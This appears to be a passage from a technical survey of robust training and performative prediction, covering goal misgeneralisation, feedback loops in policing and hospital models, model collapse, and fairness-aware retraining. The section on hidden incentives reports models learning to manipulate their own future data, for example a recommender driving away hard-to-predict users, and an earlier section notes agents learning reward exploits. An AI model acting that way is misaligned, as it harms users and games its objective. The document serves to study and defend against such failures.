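The evidence for minimax regret is stronger on a different problem, where the reward is correct but most training situations don't show which goal it rewards. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. For example, if the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, a mouse that learns to run to that corner earns almost the full reward.

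Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in 1% of the training mazes. Always running to the corner then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best average may produce a mouse that does this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen in general when such revealing situations are rare enough.

Minimising worst-case regret limits how far the mouse can fall short of the best policy in any maze. The mouse sees the whole maze, so the best possible policy has no regret in any maze. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and under any mixture of mazes it meets after training.

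Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce, so an agent could learn to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They compared *domain randomisation*, which samples mazes from a fixed mixture, with methods that keep a collection of high-regret mazes and train on those more often. The most flexible of these methods, ACCEL, also adds edited copies of the mazes.

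Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds unless at least about 10% of the mazes were revealing. In the dish world, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner world at 1%. ACCEL did so in all three worlds, even at one in 100,000, when it used each maze's exact best possible return. In the dish world, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million at the lowest shares of revealing mazes, although the regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of steps.

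In practice, the best possible return is usually unknown. When ACCEL used the highest return seen so far instead, it did worse than domain randomisation in the key world. If the mouse has never done well in a maze, the highest return seen there is low, so the estimated regret is too low in the mazes where the mouse has most to learn. The methods also failed when no training maze was revealing, unless ACCEL's edits could create one.

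Another limit of minimising worst-case regret is that learning can stall when some regret is unavoidable, for instance because the agent cannot tell apart two mazes that need different routes. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the adversary can then keep choosing situations where regret can't fall any further, even though the agent could still improve elsewhere. With the paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, the agent continues learning past that point.

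For systems with learned objectives, the most important assumption is that the reward is reliable in the revealing situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in such corner cases. If the reward were flawed, a maze with an unused exploit would have high measured regret, so the adversary would keep choosing it until the agent learned the exploit.

### Missed gains and catastrophes

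A missed gain adds as much to regret as a loss of the same size. Suppose a system must choose between two actions without knowing which of two reward functions is right.

| Action | Under the first reward | Under the second reward | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin chooses B, and minimax regret chooses A. A is reasonable if −8 means a poor answer that the user can ignore, but B is better if it means a blackout. If developers scored the blackout at −1,000, minimax regret would also choose B. But ordinary comparisons include few catastrophes, so a reward model fitted to them may badly understate how bad catastrophes are. Maximin is therefore safer when some outcomes are irreversible and at least one option avoids them. Minimax regret suits tasks where the usual downside of caution is a less useful answer.

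Minimax regret can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Adding an action C that earns −20 under the first reward and 5 under the second makes the worst regrets 13 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C. The choice then switches from A to B, even though C itself is rejected. Developers therefore have to decide which policies count as available before they can measure regret.

Both criteria depend on δ, and developers can easily set it too low. Wang and colleagues estimated a starting value by comparing proxy and gold scores on responses from the initial policy. A developer could use human ratings instead of gold scores, but the largest errors may be on responses that the initial policy almost never gives. Letting δ grow with the KL divergence allows for these errors, but the developer then has to choose the growth rate, which Wang and colleagues did using the gold model.

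## Feedback loops in deployed predictors and ways to damp them

The defences so far deal with static error, but a deployed predictor can also change the outcomes it predicts and so reinforce its own errors. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) describes a bank that charges higher interest to loan applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher interest makes default more likely, and the defaults enter the next training set as evidence that the prediction was right.

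A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. After a bank deploys a model with parameters θ, for example, its new data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ. Developers usually respond to a shift in the data by retraining, so the next model is the best fit to D(θ), and deploying it shifts the data again.

### The simplest loop

Suppose a shop forecasts a product's average daily sales and gives the product more shelf space when the forecast is high. Without a forecast, sales would average m. After the shop deploys the forecast θ, sales average m + εθ, and this average becomes the next forecast when the shop retrains the model.

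If ε = 0.5 and the first forecast is m, the next ones are 1.5m, 1.75m and so on. They converge to the solution of θ = m + εθ, which is m/(1 − ε), or 2m. The final forecast is accurate, but half of the sales exist only because of it, so a manager who took it as natural demand would overestimate that demand by a factor of two. If ε = 1.1, the forecasts grow without limit, from m to 2.1m to 3.31m, and reach 18.5m after ten retrainings.

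Traffic can respond in the opposite direction, because a forecast of congestion sends drivers elsewhere. Let θ be the predicted traffic above or below the usual level, and let ε = −1.5. Successive forecasts are then m, −0.5m, 1.75m and about −1.6m, and each misses by more than the last. A forecast of 0.4m would have been correct.

Each retraining multiplies the predictor's distance from the settling point by ε. A developer can damp the loop by moving the predictor only a fraction a of the way to the new best fit, which changes the multiplier to 1 − a(1 − ε).

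| Response ε | Settling point | Multiplier, full retraining | Multiplier, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2m | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| −1.5 | 0.4m | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 1.1 | never reached | 1.1 | 1.05 |

Damping makes an overshooting predictor converge if a is below 2/(1 − ε), which is 0.8 for the traffic forecast. It can only slow growth that reinforces itself. At ε = 1.1 the multiplier is 1 + 0.1a, which is above 1 for every positive a. With a = 0.1, the error takes about 70 updates to double instead of 7, which gives the shop time to notice the problem if somebody is monitoring the error.

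### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence that depends on three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits the response. Moving the parameters by a distance d changes the data distribution by at most εd, in Wasserstein distance.
- The *curvature* γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around the best fit.
- The *smoothness* constant L limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

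If two models differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two resulting losses differ by at most Lεd. With curvature γ, a move of at most Lεd/γ is enough to cancel this difference. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ, and it converges to a single model if

ε < γ/L

That model is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. In the shop example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and L are both 1, so the condition holds when ε is between −1 and 1. Removing 99% of the initial distance takes seven retrainings if the multiplier is 0.5 and 44 if it is 0.9.

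The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples for each. For instance, if the loss is linear in θ, the best fit always lies at one end of the permitted range, so even a tiny response to the model can make it jump back and forth between the two ends.

The condition tends to be stricter than real cases require, partly because sensitivity measures the size of a response but not its direction. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using data on 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Full retraining converged in a few rounds when people's response to the model was weak and diverged when it was strong. Updating the model one gradient step at a time, a form of damping, also converged when the response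 was weak, even though none of the settings met the theoretical condition for that method.

Many real responses have no finite sensitivity. Schools often offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can switch the help on or off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools of a jump in graduation rates at such a cutoff. In the simplest case, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 for ever, and no single forecast is stable. When the response is smooth but too strong, a stable model may exist, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one can be PPAD-hard even slightly above the threshold,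 about as hard as computing equilibria of general games.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models. They start from *no-regret* algorithms, such as gradient descent on a convex loss. Over many rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm comes to match that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight on the same data. They prove that a uniform random choice among the models the algorithm has deployed is approximately stable, however people respond. In the cutoff example, a developer could deploy 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half, for an average squared error of 0.255. Half the outcomes would be 1 and half would be 0, so no fixed forecast could have an error below 0.25 on the same outcomes.

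Each of these models has to go live, which is a problem for a platform that can release only a few dozen a year. The method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) needs only about d · log(1/s) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and s the permitted shortfall from stability. For ten parameters and s = 0.001 this is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the general rate in Farina and Perdomo's other paper implies about a million. The new method doesn't carry over to neural networks, because they have millions or billions of parameters and a loss that isn't convex.

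### Stable models that do harm

The guarantee also covers runaway loops. Suppose the shop caps its forecast at 20m and ε is 1.1. Retraining raises the forecast to the cap, where it stays. Sales now average 23m, and no permitted forecast fits them better, so the model at the cap is stable.

In hospitals, retraining can lock in a harmful treatment decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high prediction can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. As an invented example, suppose 30% of a group of patients die with full treatment and 90% die without it, and doctors withdraw treatment when the predicted risk is above 50%. If a model initially predicts a 40% risk, doctors treat the patients, and retraining lowers the prediction to 30%. If it initially predicts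 60%, they withdraw treatment, and retraining raises the prediction to 90%. Both final models are stable because each correctly predicts the death rate under the treatment decision it leads to. Retraining on the hospital's own records would never reveal that withdrawing treatment was a mistake, because under the second model nobody in the group receives it.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that developers should minimise *performative risk*, a model's loss on the data that its own deployment produces, rather than aim only for stability. They show that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. Suppose that deploying a model with parameter θ makes every data point z equal 0.6θ, and that the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ converges to zero. But the deployed model's loss is θ²/2 − 0.6θ² = −0.1θ²,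 which is highest at zero, so each retraining increases the loss.

Their alternative is to estimate how the data respond to the forecast and optimise against that estimate. If the shop observed sales of m at a forecast of 0 and 1.5m at a forecast of m, it could calculate that ε is 0.5 and immediately forecast 2m. This depends on knowing the form of the response, which here is a straight line.

A model with low performative risk can still lead to a bad outcome. In the hospital example, the expected squared error is 0.21 for the model that predicts 30% and 0.09 for the one that predicts 90%, because a nearly certain death is easier to predict. Minimising performative risk would therefore select the lethal model. Perdomo and colleagues give a milder example, in which a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts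 62.5%, which is correct. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 66.7%, although the true chance is then 63.3%. Its risk is lower despite this error because the higher prediction makes the coin more predictable.

### Runaway policing

Police records are a clear example of data that depend on earlier predictions, because officers mostly discover crime where their department sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains one ball for each recorded incident, coloured to show whether it happened in neighbourhood A or B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the neighbourhood it represents and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

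If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of A balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the initial balls, so it need not approach one half. If the rates differ at all, the department eventually sends the officer only to the neighbourhood with the higher rate. For example, if a visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, an even split of visits puts 52.4% of new records in B. This raises B's share of visits, which raises its share of records again, until the officer goes only to B.

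When the rates are this close, the mix of balls in the basic urn changes extremely slowly. In the long run, the number of A balls grows as the 10/11 power of the number of B balls, so doubling the ratio of B to A takes about 2,000 times as many B balls. The drift slows as records pile up, unless old records expire.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, with old records expiring at random. Based on public health data, the areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, so a proportional split would send 56.7% of police to the first. The simulated department ended up sending all of them there. When the first area was compared with a randomly chosen one, the starting records were even more misleading. They showed 609 incidents against 7, although estimated daily drug use was only 1.6 times as high.

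Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the police are. If the department gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight, the researchers' formula puts about 60% of police in the first Oakland area, close to the correct 56.7%. But the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

To correct for the feedback, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents, in proportion to police presence. If officers go to A 90% of the time and B 10%, the department drops 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. It then keeps records from A at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times A's crime rate, and from B at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times B's, so the records reflect the true ratio of the two crime rates. The department needs to know only its own visit probabilities, and it can filter the inputs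 without changing the prediction software.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other cities used, in 300 simulated year-long runs. The predicted split varied wildly between runs without the filter, while the filtered predictions were still noisy but stayed around the correct split. The simulations assumed that officers discovered crime at its true rate, and the researchers acknowledge that their solution might not work without this assumption. If officers recorded twice as many incidents per crime in one neighbourhood, for example, the filter would preserve that factor of two.

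### Collecting data the model did not choose

The filter corrects data after the system has influenced their selection. Statisticians more often keep every record and weight it by the inverse of its chance of selection, which has the same effect on average and wastes less data. Both methods need every option to have some chance of selection, which is the earlier coverage requirement applied to the data instead of the policy. A record from an area that gets 1% of visits counts 100 times, so a few chance incidents can change the estimate a lot, and an area with no visits produces no records to weight.

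Random exploration keeps the chance above zero. Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer sent to a random neighbourhood each day would learn the true rates. However, learning small differences this way is slow. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 11% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the department would need about 15,000 random visits to each area. Large differences take far fewer trials. In the hospital example, giving full treatment to 20 randomly chosen patients whom the model expects to die would probably be enough, since about 14 would survive instead of 2. Exploration is an option only if the developer can accept the consequences of acting against the model's advice and, in medicine, if doing so is ethical.

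A *holdout* is a random group that the model's predictions don't affect. If the shop ignored the forecast in some branches and retrained only on their sales, the forecast would stay at m however strongly sales in the other branches responded to it. It would correctly estimate natural demand but underpredict sales in the other branches, which would be 2.1m at ε = 1.1. The gap between the two groups measures the effect of the forecast, which ordinary retraining does not separate from demand. The method fails if the effect leaks into the holdout, for example because customers switch branches. Milli and colleagues caution about similar leakage on X, where the ranking algorithm also influences the chronological feed over time.

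The main advantage of randomisation over the convergence results is that it does not require a theory of how people respond. The policing simulations did not test random patrols or holdouts, so the argument for them here is based on the general reasoning behind randomised trials.

### Keeping the original data

Developers can also keep data from before deployment. This matters most for generative models, whose outputs may end up in the training data of their successors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several generations of a small language model, each on text written by the one before. Quality declined from one generation to the next, an effect they call *model collapse*. The decline was minor when they kept a tenth of the original data in each generation's training data.

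A model that learns only an average shows why this happens. If each generation fits the average of n samples from the previous one, the loop has m = 0 and ε = 1. Nothing corrects the estimate, so sampling errors add up. With samples of variance σ², the estimate's error variance is tσ²/n after t generations. The spread shrinks too, because the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of variance averages 1 − 1/n times the true value. With 100 samples per generation, only 37% of the original variance remains on average after 100 generations, and rare cases disappear first.

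Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away old data. If each generation adds its samples to all the earlier ones, a new batch moves the average by only 1/t of its sampling error. The total error variance is then

(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. They prove a similar bound for linear regression, and in their experiments with language, molecule and image models, accumulating data prevented the collapse that replacing it caused. Accumulation does require more storage and computing in every generation, unless the developer trains on a sample of the total.

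Accumulation is less effective against a self-reinforcing response. If the shop averages over all past sales, it in effect damps the loop with an a that shrinks as 1/t. At ε = 1.1 the error still grows, but takes about a thousand times as many rounds to double. Reserving a fixed share f of the training data for sales from before deployment works better, because it reduces the effective response to (1 − f)ε. At ε = 1.1, any share above 9% prevents runaway growth, but with a 10% share the forecast settles at 100m. Lowering it to 2.2m requires a 50% share.

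Even then, sales average 3.4m, so the forecast is too low for the market it has created. The original data also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the model, so a shop that gives them half the weight will be slow to notice a real change in taste. Original data are most useful when the pattern being learned is stable, like the grammar of a language.

### Removing the incentive to influence outcomes

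Ordinary retraining was enough to cause the loops above, even if the model gained nothing from changing its data. A further risk is that training might reward the model for changing its data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing who its users are, for example by driving away those who are hard to predict.

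In a small test of this feedback, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both minimises the expected squared error in the current round. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance in the next round and can be predicted perfectly. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, so it lowers the total error over the two rounds if it removes more variance than that.

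Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it adjusts the model to reduce the current error, and the benefit of manipulating future data comes a round later. The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs several models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A model that has manipulated its own future data scores better at the end of an interval, so this selection can favour manipulation even though the error measure is unchanged. In a second test, agents set to maximise only the immediate reward sometimes learned to cooperate with their future selves, under both population-based training and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method.

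Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that its changes affect another model. This worked in both tests but did not work well in their simulation of a content recommender, where population-based training had produced faster and larger shifts in users' interests. The method assumes copies of the environment that don't affect each other, which a company with one pool of users may not have.

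*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes excluding such signals from training. The training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model may depend only on a fixed dataset and prior beliefs. Nothing may reward a version for what happened after its deployment. The rule about saved versions matters in the hospital example because a developer who kept whichever model proved more accurate in use would keep the lethal one.

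The predictor still has to forecast its own effects. Bengio and colleagues train it to answer questions of the form "what is the probability of y if the system announces q?" A forecast q is self-consistent if the answer is q. The hospital example has two self-consistent forecasts, 30% and 90%. Separate code, not the predictor, chooses between them using criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as fewer deaths. If no forecast is self-consistent, as in the cutoff example, the code can release the one that comes closest to being so. It can also withhold a prediction that carries too much risk of harm.

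The safety argument is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training has no signal that points towards harm. The bound depends on these two arguments because neither number has been measured. The design also needs a step that separates facts from claims in the training data, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

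The guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, and it doesn't prevent feedback from one training run to the next. Bengio and colleagues allow later datasets to include outcomes observed after deployment as ordinary observations. A predictor that isn't optimised to influence outcomes could still be skewed by police records that an earlier version influenced, unless it also learned how the police came to collect them.

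## Robust optimisation inside a feedback loop

If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next version then trains on less of their speech and may serve them even worse. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call this *disparity amplification* and use DRO to counter it. Their method combines the two families of defence, because the developer optimises for a worst case in every round of retraining, on data that earlier models influenced.

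### How a fair model becomes unfair

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each user belongs to a group, but the developer doesn't know the groups or their sizes. In each round, the current model gives each group some average loss. Part of the group leaves, more of it if the loss is high, and newcomers join:

next users = current users × retention(loss) + newcomers

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all users, so a group with 10% of the users has 10% of the influence.

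Suppose one group's data are all 1 and another's are all −1. The model estimates a single number θ, and a group's loss is the squared distance from its data to θ. In each round, a group keeps a fraction e^(−loss) of its members, and both groups get the same number of newcomers. If the groups are the same size, the estimate is 0 and each has a loss of 1. Each then keeps 37% of its members, newcomers replace the rest, and the groups stay equal.

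But this balance is unstable. If one group exceeds its balanced size by a small fraction s and the other falls short by the same fraction, the estimate moves to s. The larger group's loss falls to about 1 − 2s, which multiplies its retention by about 1 + 2s. It therefore keeps about 1 + 3s times as many members as it would at balance. Retained members make up 1/e of a balanced group, so the next imbalance is 3s/e, or 1.10s. A split of 51% to 49% becomes twice as uneven in about seven rounds. Eventually the estimate approaches one group's value and the other group's share approaches zero. Damping would slow this drift but not stop it.

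Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that a fair and balanced state is unstable if a small change in the groups' shares changes their losses enough and users are sensitive enough to those losses. If the estimate minimises absolute error instead of squared error, it jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the group sizes differ, so no retention function can make the balance stable.

### Worst-case training without group labels

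A developer who knew the groups could minimise the loss of whichever group was worst off. Without labels, Hashimoto and colleagues guard against every reweighting of the data within a χ² ball:

minimise over θ: max over Q with χ²(Q‖P) ≤ δ of E_Q[loss]

P is the distribution of the current data. Restricting P to a group with share α multiplies the weight of each data point by at most 1/α. For a minority group, no weight then differs from 1 by more than 1/α − 1, so χ², the average squared difference, is at most (1/α − 1)². If δ is set to this value, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss of every group with a share of α or more, including groups that nobody has defined. For α = 0.2, this gives δ = 16.

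This radius is larger than necessary. The weights average 1 and never exceed 1/α, so their average square is at most 1/α, and χ² is at most 1/α − 1. For α = 0.2, a radius of 4 is enough, and a radius of 16 protects any group that makes up more than about 6% of the data.

The worst case over all these distributions reduces to a search for one number, η:

worst-case loss = min over η of { √(1+δ) · √(E_P[(loss − η)₊²]) + η }

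The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no Q in the ball can have an average loss above the expression in braces, and the best η makes the two equal. (Hashimoto and colleagues' constant is √(1+2δ), which fits a χ² defined as half of this one.)

For a fixed η, training ignores every example with a loss below η and weights each of the others by how far its loss exceeds η. The developer can run ordinary gradient descent on (loss − η)₊² and try different values of η. Suppose 80% of users have a loss of 0.1 and 20% have a loss of 0.9. With a radius of 1, the adversary raises the weight of the second group from 20% to 60%. With a radius of 4, it puts all the weight on that group, so the worst-case loss is 0.9.

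In the example with values of 1 and −1, robust training returns an estimate of 0 if the ball lets the adversary give either group more than half the weight. Any other estimate would leave one group worse off, and the adversary would concentrate on that group. At an estimate of 0, both groups keep 37% of their members in each round, so an imbalance shrinks by 63%.

### Simulated users and crowdworkers

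Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that a single linear classifier can serve well, although the best classifier for one group is only 50% accurate on the other. Each group gained 1,000 new users per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate. Under average-loss training, random fluctuations upset the balance, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO with α = 0.2 kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. In another simulation, with three groups, equal shares were the only stable state under DRO, while under average-loss training one group dominated the others in every stable state.

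They also tested an autocomplete system with crowdworkers. The training data were 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard-American English by estimated demographics. The team trained five simple next-word models with each method, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 crowdworkers retyped ten tweets from one of the two groups, rated the suggestions and reported whether they would keep using the system.

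The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English. The ratings came from real people, but the researchers simulated users leaving and returning because a live experiment would have been too expensive. The crowdworkers also didn't necessarily speak the dialect of the tweets they retyped.

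### What the guarantee assumes

The radius protects a group only while its share stays above α. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group above α stays above it in the next round if it also makes up more than α of the newcomers and its loss is low enough. The proof also assumes upper limits on retention and on the total number of users. Suppose α is 0.2 and no group keeps more than 90% of its members. A minority that makes up 40% of the newcomers then needs to keep at least 80% of its members, or at least 87.5% if it makes up only 25% of the newcomers.

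If the worst-case loss is low enough to give this retention, every protected group meets the requirement. But minimising the worst-case loss doesn't guarantee it will be low enough, and if no single model can serve both groups well, the minority may still shrink. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice. A developer who doesn't know the groups can't observe their retention or their share of newcomers.

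The method also requires that high losses reflect poor service, not faulty data. In the example with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, suppose that 5% of the data are mislabelled examples from the majority, each with a loss of 3. At a radius of 4, the adversary gives these examples 43% of the weight and the minority 49%. At the paper's radius of 16, the mislabelled examples get 92% and the minority 8%. The unnecessarily large radius can therefore shift weight away from the minority that the method is meant to protect.

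Even with clean data, the examples with the highest losses may not belong to a disadvantaged group, so Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

Finally, retention must depend on loss as it does in the model. The crowdworkers' comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words, so the training loss did not fully match their satisfaction. People without an alternative may also stay despite poor service, in which case their share of the data doesn't shrink.

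### Uncertainty about how people respond

Hashimoto and colleagues' uncertainty set covers the mix of users in the current data. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, instead consider errors in the developer's prediction of how people will respond to a deployed model. Their set contains every pattern of response that keeps the resulting data within a KL divergence δ of the developer's prediction, whichever model is deployed. They choose the model with the lowest worst-case performative risk over this set. If the true response is in the set, the model's actual performative risk is no higher than this worst case.

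One of their examples can be read as describing a seller whose sales lower the price. If the seller expects an average price of 1 − q after selling q units, the expected revenue is q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. If prices vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1, a KL budget of 0.08 allows the true average to be up to 0.4 lower. The worst-case revenue is then q(0.6 − q), which is highest at q = 0.3.

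| Units sold | Revenue if the prediction is right | Worst-case revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Xue and Sun tested the method in a lending simulation like the one in the previous section. The developer assumed a response strength of ε = 0.5. When the true strength could be far from 0.5, the robust model performed better in the worst case than the ordinary performative optimum. In a test on synthetic data with a majority and a minority group, more caution narrowed the gap between the groups' losses but raised the average loss.

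The developer has to choose δ, either from a list of plausible responses or by using a small sample from the population of interest. The method accounts for people's response in advance, so it does not address whether repeated retraining converges.

### Conditions for robust retraining to settle

Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study retraining with DRO in every round. For robust retraining, the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues, ε < γ/L, becomes

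ωε < γ/L

where ω is the most that the adversary can magnify a change in the data. If the worst-case distribution can move twice as far as the data themselves, the permitted response is half as strong.

A well-behaved loss doesn't guarantee a finite ω, because a small change in the data can make a different group the worst off, and the adversary's weights can then jump. Peet-Pare and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show when their proof's assumptions hold, and *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls these assumptions unrealistic.

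In experiments on credit data, robust and ordinary retraining converged at similar response strengths. On synthetic data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, at ε = 0.5, DRO raised minority accuracy from 54% to 66% but lowered majority accuracy from 90% to 74% and overall accuracy from 84% to 73%.

A different uncertainty set avoids the jumps. In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) let the adversary move each data point, with a penalty of c times the squared distance. If c is large enough, the adversary has a single best move, which changes smoothly with the model. They prove that robust retraining then converges, under conditions on the loss and on people's response. But a larger c also means less robustness. For the shop's sales forecast in the previous section, with half the squared error as the loss and c = 1, the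 robust loss is twice the ordinary loss, so robust training gives the same forecast as ordinary training.

### Fairness methods that unsettle retraining

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a predictor can meet a fairness criterion during training and violate it once its predictions change outcomes. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* that trying to correct this by applying common fairness methods in every round can prevent retraining from settling.

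They study *state-dependent* performative prediction, where the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the deployed model. In user retention, for example, the number of users who stay depends on how many there were. Ordinary retraining in this setting can converge to a state that excludes a whole group. In one of their examples, two groups have the values 1 and 0 and start with 70% and 30% of the users. The first estimate is 0.7, which gives the groups losses of 0.09 and 0.49. The larger group's share then grows by a tenth of the difference between the losses, to 74%, and the process continues until only that group remains.

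One common remedy penalises the variance of the groups' losses. A model can reduce this variance by performing worse for the better-off group, so the penalty can make the objective curve downwards where the original loss curved upwards. In Jin and colleagues' example, the curvature falls to −0.4 at one point. The objective still has a single minimum, so the example shows only that the usual convergence guarantee no longer applies, although they treat positive curvature as necessary for convergence.

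Their example against DRO has two groups with the values 1 and −1, and the first group's share of the data is (1 + θ)/2, where θ is the current estimate. At θ = −0.2, the second group has 60% of the data and the first has the higher loss. The adversary gives the first group 60% of the weight, so the refitted estimate is 0.2. This reverses the groups' roles, so the next estimate is −0.2, and the estimate keeps alternating between these two values.

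However, the oscillation comes from the order of the steps, not from the feedback loop. The procedure refits the model to weights that were worst for the previous model, which would cause an oscillation even if the shares never changed. With a permanent even split, the estimate would alternate between about −0.38 and 0.38. An exact solution of the min–max problem that Jin and colleagues state would be θ = 0 in the first round and would stay there. The example is still a useful warning for developers who update the adversary's weights only once per deployment.

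Jin and colleagues propose replacing the variance penalty with a penalty on squared losses:

average loss + κ · Σ (share of group) · (loss of group)²

Groups with higher losses get more influence, but no group's influence is negative, so the model cannot gain by serving anyone worse. Squaring each individual's loss instead removes the need for group labels. Another version multiplies each group's weight by 1 + κ times its loss in the previous round. This also relies on old losses, but the weights change gradually. In the example that oscillated, with κ = 0.5, the estimate goes from −0.2 to −0.07 to −0.02 and converges to 0.

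The protection makes the condition for convergence stricter. In the state-dependent setting, ordinary retraining converges if ε(1 + L/γ) < 1. The squared penalties multiply L by 1 + 2κM, where M is the highest possible loss. If L = γ and κ = M = 1, the upper limit on the response ε falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

In tests on synthetic data and credit records, with simulated responses, all three methods reduced the gap between the groups' losses, and a higher κ reduced it further. They also helped with a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, although the network does not meet the theorem's conditions and two of the methods were unstable on it at the highest κ.

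### Which loops robustness stabilises

Solving DRO exactly can also make a stable loop diverge. In an example by Peet-Pare and colleagues, a model estimates the mean of data from two groups in fixed proportions. After an estimate θ is deployed, the minority, with 20% of the data, has a mean of 2θ and the majority has a mean of θ/2. Ordinary retraining gives 0.2 × 2θ + 0.8 × θ/2 = 0.8θ, so the estimate shrinks towards zero. DRO gives 1.25θ, the midpoint of the two means, where the groups' losses are equal. Starting from 4, the estimate after ten rounds is 0.4 with ordinary retraining and 37 with DRO.

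The result depends on which group responds more strongly.

| Share of the group with mean 2θ | Multiplier, ordinary retraining | Multiplier, DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 1.25 |

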